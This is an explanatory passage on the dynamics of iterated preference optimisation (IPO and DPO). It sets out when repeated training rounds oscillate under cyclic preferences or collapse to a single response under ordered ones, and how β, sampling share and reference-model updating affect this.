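Fresh data make each round of training depend on the one before. Chen, He and colleagues analyse this loop for IPO, with a single prompt and a fixed set of responses. Let $P$ be the table of chances that one response beats another, and $\pi_t$ the model in round $t$. The next model is

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\,u}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-u}\; \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} P\mu_t\right), \qquad \mu_t = s\,\pi_t + (1-s)\,\pi_0$$

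Here $\mu_t$ is the mixture of responses that raters compare, and $P\mu_t$ gives each response's chance of beating a random one from that mixture. The loop has two settings, $s$ and $u$. The first, $s$, is the share of comparison responses that come from the current model, with the rest coming from a fixed source $\pi_0$. The second, $u$, is how closely the reference model follows the current model. At $u = 0$ the reference model never changes, and at $u = 1$ each round uses the previous round's model as its reference.

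The outcome depends on the preferences. Suppose first that they form a cycle of three responses, each beating the next with probability $\tfrac12 + g$, and that the original reference model and the fixed source both give all three equally often. An even split is then an equilibrium, but the model oscillates around it and never settles if

$$u^2 + \frac{g^2 s^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

Suppose preferences form a cycle in which each response beats the next 75% of the time, the reference model is fixed, and all responses are sampled from the current model. The model oscillates if β is below about 0.14, and a more general theorem guarantees that it settles if β is above about 0.22. If the developer replaces the reference model in every round, the model oscillates whatever the value of β, because each round moves it towards the response that beats the currently popular one and there is no fixed reference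 model to pull it back.

When the answers have a consistent ordering, the danger is that the model collapses. The table shows how the share of A changes when the earlier answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, β is 0.1, and all comparison responses come from the current model.

| Round | Original reference model kept | Reference model replaced each round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
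| 1 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 83% | 98% |
| 3 | 83% | 99.8% |

Chen, He and colleagues prove that when preferences are strongly ordered in this way, a model trained with full replacement always ends up giving a single response. A fixed anchor prevents complete collapse, but the model can still get arbitrarily close to it as β shrinks, or as $u$ approaches one while $s$ is above zero.

Collapse in this model removes variety but keeps the response that raters like best, so it is not over-optimisation in the usual sense. The risk is greater with real labels, because a mistaken preference for one response would also grow from round to round.

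To see how often this happens, the team used the human ratings in HelpSteer to build tables of preferences among four responses. They based each comparison on one randomly chosen quality, such as correctness, so the preferences could form cycles. They kept 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a strong ordering, and ran the equations for 3,000 rounds on each. A smaller β, more sampling from the current model, and a reference model that followed the current model more closely all made oscillation stronger and variety lower on average. These runs simulate the equations without training a language model, and 3,000 rounds is far more than any of the training experiments described here used. Chen, He and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO.

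They advise keeping part of the original reference model, mixing in some comparisons from a fixed source and avoiding a very small β. TR-DPO and other methods that update the reference model lose some of this protection but let the trained model move further from the original. In the strongly ordered case, a more varied fixed source does not prevent the concentration either, because in the analysis its effect is small compared with those of β, $s$ and $u$.
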